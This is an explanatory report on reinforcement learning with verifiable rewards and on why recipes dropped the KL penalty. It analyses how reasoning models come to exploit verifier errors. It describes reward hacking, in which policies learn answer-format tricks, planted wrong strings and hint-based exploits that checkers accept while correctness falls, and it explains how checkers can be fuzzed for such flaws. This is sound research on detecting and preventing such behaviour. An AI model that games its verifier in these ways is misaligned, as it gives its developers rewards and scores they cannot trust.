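# How reasoning models trained without a KL penalty exploited their verifiers

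## Verifiable rewards, the KL penalty and why it was dropped

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, often thousands of words, before answering. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check assigns the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such checks, traces the term to the training recipe for the Tülu 3 models and credits DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with making the method popular.

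Most of these training recipes use an algorithm that originally included a KL penalty, a term that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. Starting in early 2025, several prominent recipes dropped the penalty, partly because their developers thought automatic checks were hard to game. Models have still gamed some of those checks, and how much the penalty would have helped is disputed.

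### How a verifiable reward works

The verifier is the program that checks a response and issues the reward. The model being trained is called the policy because, mathematically, it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

Suppose the prompt asks for the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5 and tells the model to put its final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame. The policy produces a long response that ends in `\boxed{1}`. The verifier extracts the 1, confirms that it matches the stored answer, and returns a reward of 1. If the box contains a different number or is missing, the reward is 0. The verifier doesn't check the reasoning, so a correct guess gets the same reward as a correct answer reached by valid reasoning.

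Most answers are more complicated than a single digit, and a checker that compares strings will treat equivalent answers such as "1/2" and "0.5" as different. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a verifier that normalises the text and then tests for equality with SymPy, a computer-algebra library. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, changed the problems instead. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model rewrote the question to ask for a + b + c, so that the checker only had to compare integers.

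For code, the verifier runs the response. If the prompt asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, the verifier calls the function on stored inputs such as [3, 1, 2] and [5, 4] and checks that it returns 3 and 5. The Olmo team tried two rewards, the share of tests passed and a stricter one that equals 1 only when every test passes. For several of *Olmo 3*'s datasets, a language model wrote both a solution and the tests. The team then kept the problems whose solution passed more than 80% of the tests and discarded the tests that the solution failed. The remaining tests agree with one model-written program, but this doesn't guarantee that they match the task.

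When a task has no answer key that a rule can check responses against, developers use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the response and returns a score.

### GRPO and its KL term

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that turns these rewards into updates. For each prompt $q$ the policy samples a group of $G$ responses $o_1,\dots,o_G$, and these receive rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$. Each response then gets an advantage, which measures how far it did better or worse than its group:

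$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If two responses in a group of eight earn a reward of 1 and six earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each of the two accepted responses then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the other six gets about −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards do not change the policy.

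The policy's parameters $\theta$ then move so as to increase the objective

$$\mathcal J(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big(\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

$$r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}$$

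where

- $\mathbb E$ is the average over prompts and sampled groups, $|o_i|$ the length of response $i$ in tokens (words or pieces of words), $o_{i,t}$ its token at position $t$, and $o_{i,<t}$ everything before that token;
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy as it stands now, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ the recent copy of it that generated the group;
- $r_{i,t}$ is the factor by which the policy has raised or lowered a token's probability since that copy;
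- $\varepsilon$ is the clipping range, commonly 0.2;
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen model, usually the one from which training started;
- $\beta$ is the KL coefficient, which sets the weight of the penalty.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) defines the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, for this setting as the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. In training, *DeepSeekMath* estimates it token by token as $\rho-\log\rho-1$, with $\rho=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 where the reference gave 0.25, then ρ is 0.5 and the estimate is about 0.19. The penalty for that token lowers the objective by about 0.008 at β = 0.04 and by about 0.0002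 at β = 0.001.

GRPO and the older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) use the KL penalty for the same purpose. GRPO puts it directly into the training loss, while PPO traditionally subtracts it from the reward, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

### What the penalty was for

The penalty comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. The responses in those comparisons come from the starting policy or something close to it, so the reward model is most reliable on similar text. As training moves the policy away from such text, the reward model has to extrapolate, and the policy can drift into text that scores well but that nobody would prefer. According to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*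 (2025), β is set above zero so that the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in terms of two rewards. The designer has a true reward in mind but can only compute a proxy for it. The KL penalty helps keep the proxy accurate by keeping the policy's outputs close to those the proxy was built on.

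GRPO's KL term comes from this older setting. *DeepSeekMath* scored responses with a learned reward model and set the KL coefficient β to 0.04. It trained the reward model on labels from a rule that marked answers only right or wrong, and the model could then give graded scores. Later recipes kept GRPO and the rule but dropped the reward model, which raised the question of what purpose the KL term still served.

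### The reasons developers gave for removing it

The plainest reason to drop the KL penalty, and one nobody disputes, is that doing so saves memory and computation. The KL term needs the reference policy's probability for every token the policy generates, so training has to keep a second full model in memory and run it on every response. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which also proposed the GRPO variant known as Dr. GRPO, counts this saving as an advantage of setting β = 0.

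A reasoning model may also need to diverge far from its initial model. According to *DAPO*, reinforcement learning from human feedback aims to adjust a model's behaviour while keeping it close to the initial model, but a model that learns to reason at length can end up with a very different distribution, so "this restriction is not necessary". This argument explains why the penalty might slow learning, but not whether diverging that far is safe. *DAPO* also does not measure the effect of removing the penalty by itself. Its ablation table shows scores on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rising from 30 to 50 points as five other techniques are added one at a time, but it has no row for the KL term.

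The Olmo team removed the KL term "as a common practice", citing *DAPO*, Dr. GRPO and *GLM-4.5* (2025), the report on a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. They say this allows less restricted updates without causing unstable training or over-optimisation, in which reward rises while real quality falls. Their own long run gives this claim fair support, with one possible exception. They trained Olmo 3 Think 32B for 750 steps and later continued to 2,300. Mathematics and instruction-following scores kept rising and most other benchmarks held steady, but AlpacaEval, on which a language model rates chat answers, fell by 5 points. That drop could be mild over-optimisation or just the result of a training mix heavy in mathematics and formatting constraints.

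The reason for dropping the penalty that matters most for exploitation is confidence in the verifier. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that a rule-based verifier removes the concern about distributional shift, which the penalty guarded against, and so "allows us to remove the KL term". *DAPO* presents its rule-based reward as a way to avoid the reward hacking that affects learned reward models. *GLM-4.5* excludes the KL loss without giving a reason, but describes mathematics and code as domains with highly precise reward signals. Gupta and Joshi find this confidence widespread. PRIME, a method they cite, calls exact answer matching unhackable, and an earlier survey treats RLVR as having nearly eliminated reward hacking, on the grounds that a policy cannot trick a compiler.

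This argument has some merit, because a rule applies the same comparison to every response, whereas a learned reward model was fitted only on some kinds of response. In the measurements that Gupta and Joshi collect, rule-based mathematics checkers also have a precision of at least 0.99, meaning that at least 99 in 100 of the answers they accept are correct. But a consistent rule can still differ from what the designer wanted, and it may do so more often on some kinds of response than on others. The precision figures come from fixed collections of responses, while training shifts the responses towards whatever the rule accepts. To conclude that distance from the starting model no longer matters, one must also assume that the rule makes few wrong acceptances on responses that model would rarely write. None of these reports tests that assumption.

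### Who still uses it

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) is the best-known recipe that keeps the KL penalty. It reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that for mathematics a weak penalty, or none, can give better results. It also corrects the estimator described above, whose original version produces very large, noisy gradients when the policy gives a token a much lower probability than the reference does. These gradients can destabilise training, so some of the penalty's bad reputation may be due to the estimator.

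Smaller projects often keep a very light penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses β = 0.001 against a frozen copy of the base model. *Euston* (2026), which trains an 8-billion-parameter model to label mathematical statements as true or false, uses the same value and describes it as low enough to leave the policy substantial freedom.

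Omitting the KL penalty is common enough in 2026 that papers mention it in passing. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists a KL coefficient of 0.0 among its settings. Ackermann and colleagues write that recent papers drop the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards because it slows training and may not improve the result. They warn that omitting it risks reward hacking when a reward model or an LLM judge scores the outputs.

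That warning already applies to published recipes that use LLM judges, which the argument about rule-based verifiers does not cover. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains a model to check proofs with no KL penalty, and another language model, gpt-oss-120b, assigns the reward. *Olmo 3* also omits the KL penalty, and about a fifth of its reinforcement-learning prompts are general chat, for which an LLM judge scores the responses.

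| Recipe | Source of the reward | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | learned reward model | β = 0.04 |
| *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* | answer matcher | none |
| *DAPO* | answer matcher, integer answers | none |
| *GLM-4.5*, reasoning stage | mostly programmatic checks | none |
| *Olmo 3* | answer matcher, unit tests, constraint checks, LLM judge | none |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | rules for reasoning and agent tasks, a model for general tasks | term kept, strength depends on domain |
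| *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* | answer matcher, with an LLM re-checking some rejections | β = 0.001 |
| *Euston* | match of a boxed True or False | β = 0.001 |
| *AdvancedMathBench* | LLM judge | none |

### What still limits a policy when β = 0

Without the KL penalty, the clip function in the objective still limits each step. When a response has a positive advantage and the policy has already raised a token's probability by the factor 1 + ε, the clipped term becomes constant and that token no longer contributes to the gradient. *DAPO* gives an example with ε = 0.2, in which a token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit because its nominal ceiling is 1.08. To give rare tokens more room, *DAPO* raises the upper range to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. *Olmo 3* and *AdvancedMathBench*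 also set the upper range above the lower.

But the clipping range is relative to $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, which changes every round, so small increases can compound. A token whose probability starts at 0.01 and rises by the full 20% each round passes 0.5 after 22 rounds, or after 16 if the limit is 28%. Training runs last for hundreds or thousands of steps. Clipping also has no effect when developers make only one update per batch of responses, as in *DeepSeekMath* and the experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, because the policy is still identical to $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ at that update and the ratio is exactly 1.

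How far a policy moves during training depends on the learning rate, which scales every parameter change, and on when the developers stop. Learning rates in these recipes are small: 5 × 10⁻⁷ in *AdvancedMathBench*, 10⁻⁶ in *DAPO*, and 3 × 10⁻⁶ in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Developers can also limit movement by stopping before a held-out score begins to fall, if they track one. These settings restrict how far the policy can move in a given time, but only the KL term pulls it back towards its starting point.

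### Errors, exploits and the KL status of a run

The true reward is the score a response would get under the check the designer intended. Researchers cannot compute it directly, so they estimate it with a stricter or held-out test. A false negative is a correct response that the verifier rejects, such as "0.5" when the key is "1/2". A false positive is an incorrect response that the verifier accepts. In the earlier coding example, a program that starts its running maximum at zero passes because it correctly returns 3 for [3, 1, 2] and 5 for [5, 4], but no test catches that it returns 0 instead of −2 for [−4, −2].

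GRPO gives a false positive the same advantage as a correct response in the same group. Whether this does lasting harm depends on the kind of error. If a verifier accepts one wrong answer in ten at random, the accepted wrong answers share no feature that the policy could learn to repeat. Gupta and Joshi distinguish these random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response. They call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it. An exploit is a false positive that the policy produces more often as training proceeds because it earns reward. The faulty maximum program is an exploit only if the reward makes its share of the responses grow.

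This report labels the KL penalty in each run below as "absent" if the developers state that the coefficient β is zero or that they removed the term, "present" if they give a nonzero value, and "not disclosed" otherwise. An undisclosed setting is never counted as absent. Where β is given, its size matters, since a coefficient of 0.04 weights the penalty forty times as heavily as 0.001.

This rule is necessary because papers often print the full GRPO objective as background, as *SpeCal* (2026) does, and the β in that general formula can take any value, including zero. Some papers also use the term "KL penalty" for a different quantity. In *One Tool Is Enough* (2025), which trains an agent to navigate code repositories, the "KL divergence penalty" measures distance from the previous policy. It limits the size of each step, much as clipping does, but does not pull the policy towards the starting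 model.

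## What a KL penalty does to an exploit, in theory

For a single prompt and a reward of 0 or 1, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective has an exact formula. Among accepted responses, this policy keeps the reference policy's ratio of correct answers to exploits. Depending on the prompt, those responses may be mostly correct answers or mostly exploits.

### The optimum for one prompt

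Treat each complete response $y$ as a single choice, and let $R(y)$ be 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. The best policy maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

subject to the probabilities summing to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint, setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$R(y)-\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)-\lambda=0 .$$

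Solving for $\pi(y)$, and choosing $\lambda$ so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{R(y')/\beta}.$$

A correct answer and an exploit both have $R=1$, so the formula multiplies both by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}/Z$. Their ratio stays as it was in the reference policy:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{exploit})}{\pi^*(\text{correct})}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{exploit})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{correct})}.$$

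The formula is a standard result. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, apply it to verifier errors and describe training at this optimum as a filter that raises the total probability of accepted responses without changing their probabilities relative to each other. This holds for every β above zero, and β only determines how much probability moves from rejected responses to accepted ones.

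At β = 0 the objective is just the probability that the verifier accepts the answer. A policy that always answers correctly scores 1, and so does a policy that always exploits the verifier, or any mixture of the two. Since the objective doesn't distinguish between them, which one results depends on the path that training takes.

### An easy prompt and a hard prompt

Suppose that on an easy prompt the reference policy answers correctly with probability 0.20 and produces an exploit with probability 0.001. Exploits then make up 0.001/0.201, or about 0.5%, of its accepted responses. On a hard prompt, suppose the exploit is just as likely but the probability of a correct answer is 0.000001. Exploits then make up about 99.9% of accepted responses before any training.

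| β | Easy: correct | Easy: exploit | Hard: correct | Hard: exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 20% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 64.7% | 0.3% | 0.0007% | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 87.1% | 0.4% | 0.003% | 2.7% |
| 0.145 | 99.1% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 49.7% |
| 0.04 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

At the KL coefficients used in published recipes, 0.04 and 0.001, the policy ends up almost always answering the easy prompt correctly and almost always exploiting the verifier on the hard one. A penalty large enough to keep the exploit rate below 3% on the hard prompt also limits correct answers on the easy prompt to 87%.

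A developer who pooled the two prompts would see exploits rise from 1% of accepted responses to about 50%, even though the ratio on each prompt had not changed. This happens because the hard prompt contributes almost none of the accepted responses at first and half of them at the end. Li and colleagues point out this effect and therefore compute the exploit share for each prompt before averaging. In their small test environment, filtering alone would raise the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points.

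### How large β would have to be

If the policy moves entirely to an exploit that began at probability 0.001, the KL divergence is ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9. The penalty is then 6.9β, while the reward rises from nearly 0 to 1, so the penalty outweighs the reward only if β exceeds 1/6.9, or roughly 0.145. The optimal policy changes gradually around this value, and at β = 0.145 it still uses the exploit about half the time.

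An exploit's starting frequency $f$ is the probability that the policy produces it before reinforcement learning begins. The break-even value of β for that exploit is $1/\ln(1/f)$. A smaller β can therefore hold back a rarer exploit, but the break-even value falls slowly as $f$ decreases. At β = 0.04, the break-even starting frequency is $e^{-25}$, about one in 72 billion. Training reinforces only responses that the policy samples, and the policy would almost never sample an exploit that rare.

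On the hard prompt, the penalty also discourages the correct answer, because it favours responses that were already likely under the reference policy, whether or not they are right. A policy that always gives the correct answer has a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, from the reference policy, twice that of one that always uses the exploit. On the easy prompt, the divergence for the correct answer is only ln(5), or 1.6 nats.

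### Which way training drifts without the penalty

At β = 0 the simplest model of training gives each response its own adjustable score and follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. In that model, as Li and colleagues show, the log-odds of an exploit against the correct answer change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi(\text{exploit})}{\pi(\text{correct})}=\big(\pi(\text{exploit})-\pi(\text{correct})\big)(1-V),$$

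where $V$ is the probability that the verifier accepts a response. Whichever of the two starts ahead pulls further ahead, and the drift slows as $V$ approaches 1.

On the easy prompt, the correct answer starts out more likely than the exploit, so training without a penalty pushes the exploit's share of accepted responses below 0.5%, while a KL penalty would hold it at 0.5%. On the hard prompt, the exploit starts out more likely, and without a penalty its share rises slightly from 99.9%. There is little reason to want the penalty on either prompt. The penalty is more useful on a prompt where the exploit starts with probability 0.2 and the correct answer with probability 0.1. The penalised optimum keeps a third of accepted responses correct, whereas training without a penalty tends to shift probability towards the exploit.

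This may not hold with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Adam adjusts its step size separately for each parameter, and Li and colleagues note that an exploit can then overtake a correct answer that began ahead of it.

### Where the arithmetic stops applying

Real training runs end before they reach the optimum. With eight responses per group, about one group in 125 on the hard prompt contains an exploit, and about one in 125,000 contains a correct answer. In the other groups, every response gets the same reward, so there is no update from the reward. A short run might therefore leave the exploit rare, and a longer one might sample the exploit but never the correct answer. Ordinary gradient steps also don't necessarily preserve the ratio of exploits to correct answers on the way to the optimum.

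GRPO also rescales the reward by dividing it by the standard deviation within each group. For 0/1 rewards the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the gap between accepted and rejected responses. By the same rough arithmetic, the break-even β for the exploit above rises from 0.145 to at least 0.29, and to about 0.44 in a group of eight with one accepted response. The rescaling weakens the penalty relative to the reward, whether the accepted response is correct or an exploit. Gupta and Joshi note that the Dr. GRPO variant omits this division.

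The formula also treats a whole response as one choice, while GRPO applies β at each token. GRPO averages the reward and KL terms over the same tokens, so response length alone does not change their balance. But it computes each token's penalty given the preceding text, so it does not penalize an early token for the unlikely text that token leads to. Developers could therefore use 0.145 as a guide to scale but could not copy it as a setting.

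The theory's largest omission is that a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes a response more likely on one prompt can also make it more likely on others.

### When prompts share parameters

Li and colleagues studied this in a setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly. They used 64 single-digit multiplication problems, 100 possible two-digit responses and a transformer with about 100,000 parameters. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right product and one planted wrong string. They kept the number of accepted errors fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong string.

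When the verifier accepts the string on one problem, training raises the string's probability there and, through shared parameters, also raises it somewhat on other problems. Rejection lowers the probability in the same way. Each problem's weight in this process depends on how often the policy produces the string on it, so a problem where it never does contributes nothing. In a simplified version of the dynamics, the string becomes more likely relative to the correct answer when the weighted share of its probability on problems where the verifier accepts it exceeds the policy's overall pass rate. Because the pass rate rises during training, a wrong answer can spread early and become less common later.

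Without a KL penalty, exploits started at 12.8% of accepted responses. When each wrong string worked on only one problem, that share fell to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97%. When one string worked on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, so this setting alone does not show that training amplifies exploits. At three times the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. With sampled GRPO, also without a penalty, it rose by 66 points. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the result no longer depended on how many problems shared the string, which is good evidence that the shared parameters caused that dependence.

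The KL penalty behaved as the formula predicts, which sometimes meant preserving exploits that training would otherwise have removed. For strings that worked on one problem, raising β to 0.3 returned the exploit share to its starting value and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

This mechanism applies more to exploits that work across problems, such as overwriting a test file, than to a flaw in one problem's tests. It is not known whether the mechanism is as strong in a large model. Li and colleagues introduced their exploits through supervised training, and the direction of the drift depended on the learning rate. They present their explanation of why earlier language-model studies disagree as an untested hypothesis.

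### A limit on distance, not direction

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a more general condition for when exploits gain ground. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer, no KL penalty, and training that follows the exact gradient. Let $G$ be the correct responses, $H$ the exploits and $N$ the rejected responses, and let $q$ be the share of exploits among accepted responses. For each group, let $s$ be the gradient of the logarithm of its total probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises that logarithm fastest. The exploit share grows exactly when

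$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0 .$$

The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when parameter changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct responses. This could happen, for example, if learning to finish with a boxed answer helped guesses more than solutions. The term can also be negative, in which case it holds exploits back.

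The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It is proportional to the exploit share, so if the gradients are held fixed, a larger share makes the term push harder towards further growth. If every response has its own separate score, the whole condition simplifies to whether the exploit is more probable than the correct answer, as in the drift described earlier.

Correctness can rise even as exploits make up a growing share of accepted responses, provided that total acceptance rises fast enough. In a small simulated task, Moya and colleagues found that correctness rose when exploits began at 10% of accepted responses, rose and then fell when they began at 30%, and fell throughout when they began at 50%.

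They also trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong. They first gave the model supervised training on equal numbers of correct answers and exploits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of test responses, but only 2.2% of test responses were correct. The main text gives no KL coefficient for this run. If the model began GRPO producing correct answers and exploits about equally often, the one-prompt formula suggests that about half of the accepted responses would still be correct at the optimum with a KL penalty.

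In general, a KL penalty cannot guarantee selective control, which Moya and colleagues define as lowering the probability of exploits without lowering the probability of correct answers. They prove that no method using only the verifier's feedback can guarantee it. Their proof compares two possible worlds, where the correct responses in one are the exploits in the other. The verifier accepts the same responses in both, so training produces identical records and the method makes identical updates. An update that reduces exploits in one world therefore reduces correct answers in the other.

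The result concerns guarantees that hold for every possible labelling. A method may still succeed on a particular task, but it needs outside information about correctness. When Moya and colleagues checked a quarter of accepted responses against the true answer and used those checks to correct the updates, the digit model reached 95.2% correctness.

Appendix C.3.5 of the same work applies the argument to the KL penalty. If training starts at the reference policy with pass rate $p_0$ and follows the exact gradient, the divergence $K$ cannot exceed $(1-p_0)/\beta$. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in the probability of an exploit to $\sqrt{K/2}$. So the penalty bounds how far the policy moves, but it does not determine whether it moves towards correct answers or exploits.

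The bound on distance is also loose at ordinary settings. With a pass rate near zero and β = 0.04, it allows 25 nats, which limits the change in exploit probability to about 3.5. Since a probability can't change by more than 1, the limit excludes nothing until β exceeds about 0.5. To guarantee a change below 10 percentage points, β would have to be about 50.

An older experiment on learned reward models is consistent with this account. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained policies against a proxy reward model and scored them with a larger "gold" model that stood in for human judgement. The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. A KL penalty acted like early stopping. At any given distance from the starting point, the penalised policy earned more proxy reward but no measurably better gold score.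 Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. The experiment also doesn't test RLVR directly, because a learned reward model has different errors from an answer matcher.

### Random errors

A KL penalty has a different effect when the verifier's mistakes do not depend on what the response contains. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model such a verifier by the rate at which it accepts correct responses minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, a difference they call J. Without a penalty, the probability of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero if J is positive and grows towards one if J is negative. With a penalty, it settles at a unique point in between:

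- if J is positive, below its value in the reference policy but above zero;
- if J is zero, exactly at its value in the reference policy;
- if J is negative, above its value in the reference policy but below one.

The KL penalty prevents complete collapse when the verifier is misleading, but when the verifier is only noisy, the penalty leaves errors that longer training would otherwise have removed. If the penalty's coefficient β is very small, training settles close to the collapse or success it would have reached without the penalty.

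This part of the work is only theoretical, because Rad and colleagues ran their experiments with no KL penalty (β = 0). Those runs, on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B, support the dividing line at J = 0. The model's accuracy rose from about 12.8% to 20.8% with a perfect verifier and fell to 0.16% with one at J = −0.1. Gupta and Joshi describe separate experiments with a KL penalty, in which random reward flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Those runs also lacked clipping, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the penalty may explain only part of the loss.

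The reassuring result for positive J depends on the verifier's errors being random. On the hard prompt above, the verifier accepts every correct answer and only one wrong answer in a thousand from the reference policy, so J starts at 0.999. As the policy moves to the exploit, the verifier accepts nearly all the wrong answers it now receives, and J falls almost to zero.

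## Answer-format tricks against rule-based mathematics checkers

A rule-based mathematics checker finds the final answer in a response, converts it to a standard form and tests whether it equals the stored answer. An error at any step can make the checker reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. In practice, its errors are mostly rejections of correct answers, and the formatting habits policies have learned in response are fairly harmless. But when researchers planted a systematic false positive in such a checker, some policies lost nearly all their accuracy.

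### Find, normalise, compare

A rule-based checker finds the answer in a response by looking for a marker, such as a box or the words "Final answer". If it accepts only boxed answers, it rejects a correct answer in plain prose. If it takes the first number it finds and the stored answer is 1/3, it accepts a response that mentions 1/3 first and then concludes 1/4. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that reasoning models make finding the answer harder because their long responses contain many intermediate results.

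Normalising an answer removes differences that don't affect its value, such as extra spaces, a full stop after the number, or the dollar signs that mark mathematics in LaTeX. A checker that removes too little rejects correct answers, but removing too much can make different answers match. For example, a checker that deletes percent signs treats 5% and 5 as the same answer.

In the last step, a computer-algebra system would accept 12/36 for 1/3, but a string comparison would not. Some checkers also compare decimal values and allow a small difference, so 0.3333 passes for 1/3. This tolerance also lets through wrong answers that are close to the correct one.

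### Measured error rates

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured these errors without training a model. She rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their value and counted how many rewrites each of four checkers accepted. She also altered answers to make them wrong, for example by adding 1. Two of the checkers were configurations of Math-Verify, a widely used open-source library from Hugging Face.

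| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures | Off-by-one answers accepted, reference ≥ 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from *DeepSeekMath* | 95.2% | whitespace and punctuation | 0% |
| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic tests | 87.3% | unreduced fractions it could not parse | 100% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | whitespace and punctuation | 0% |
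| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | whitespace and punctuation | 0% |

Most of these failures have little to do with mathematics. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration, which accepted some expressions but rejected the same expressions followed by a full stop. The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so readers can't tell from the library's name alone which answers earn a reward.

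The cascade accepts some off-by-one answers because its numeric test allows a relative difference of one part in 10,000. An answer of 10,001 passes if the reference is 10,000, but 9,001 fails if the reference is 9,000. The cascade accepted none of the 1,081 off-by-one answers with references below 10,000 and all 206 with references of 10,000 or more. The overall false-positive rate of 16.0% is therefore an average over two groups with rates of 0% and 100%.

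A policy could gain little from this flaw on many datasets. AIME answers, for instance, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, all below the threshold. On problems with larger answers, the policy has no incentive to get the last digit right, but its answer still has to be very close.

Models don't produce all these rewrites equally often, so Xin's acceptance rates don't estimate how many correct answers a training run would lose. Gupta and Joshi collect measurements on real responses, in which rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers on average, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general-science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* also finds that rule-based checkers miss correct answers in unfamiliar formats, and that policies can hack matchers built from language models.

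These false negatives slow training and can lower the final score. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, correcting them raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46. The planted false positives described below caused much larger losses.

### Fuzzing a checker before training

Developers can look for a checker's false positives before they train a model. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many generated inputs to find those it mishandles. Ray's tool takes a problem with a known answer and generates correct completions and particular kinds of wrong ones, such as a response with two contradictory answers. It runs each completion through the checker being tested and a stricter one, and records every completion that only the checker being tested accepts.

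A deliberately faulty mathematics checker that took the first number anywhere in the text passed 83% of the wrong completions. Requiring a marked final answer cut that to 23%. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no further difference on these cases, and stricter parsing of numbers then brought it to zero. The contradiction check might have caught more if Ray had added it first.

Ray also tested Math-Verify, which accepted 10 of 60 completions that were wrong under his stricter rules. All 10 contained the correct value in prose but didn't mark it as the final answer. Whether that is an error depends on what the developer asked for, and Ray describes it as a mismatch between two sets of rules. A stricter checker built on SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76% of all the test completions, compared with 90% for Math-Verify.

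Simple search found an error in the faulty checker within two queries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four in all 100. This is weak evidence of how soon a language model would find one, because the search drew from a fixed pool of templates that already contained the exploits. Fuzzing can show that a checker has an exploitable error, but to learn how often a model triggers that error at the start of training, a developer has to sample responses from that model.

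### Format habits that policies learned

Gupta and Joshi, citing *xVerify*, report that policies trained against Math-Verify learned to append an extra box to their responses to pass the check. They list this among the ways policies work around false negatives, where a checker rejects a correct answer. If the boxed answer is correct, the extra box gains only the reward the response deserved, so it is not an exploit by this report's definition. The benefit of a box also depends on the settings, since Xin's four checkers accepted between 0% and 75.1% of boxed answers. Gupta and Joshi give no KL coefficient for the run, so it can't be counted as a case without the penalty.

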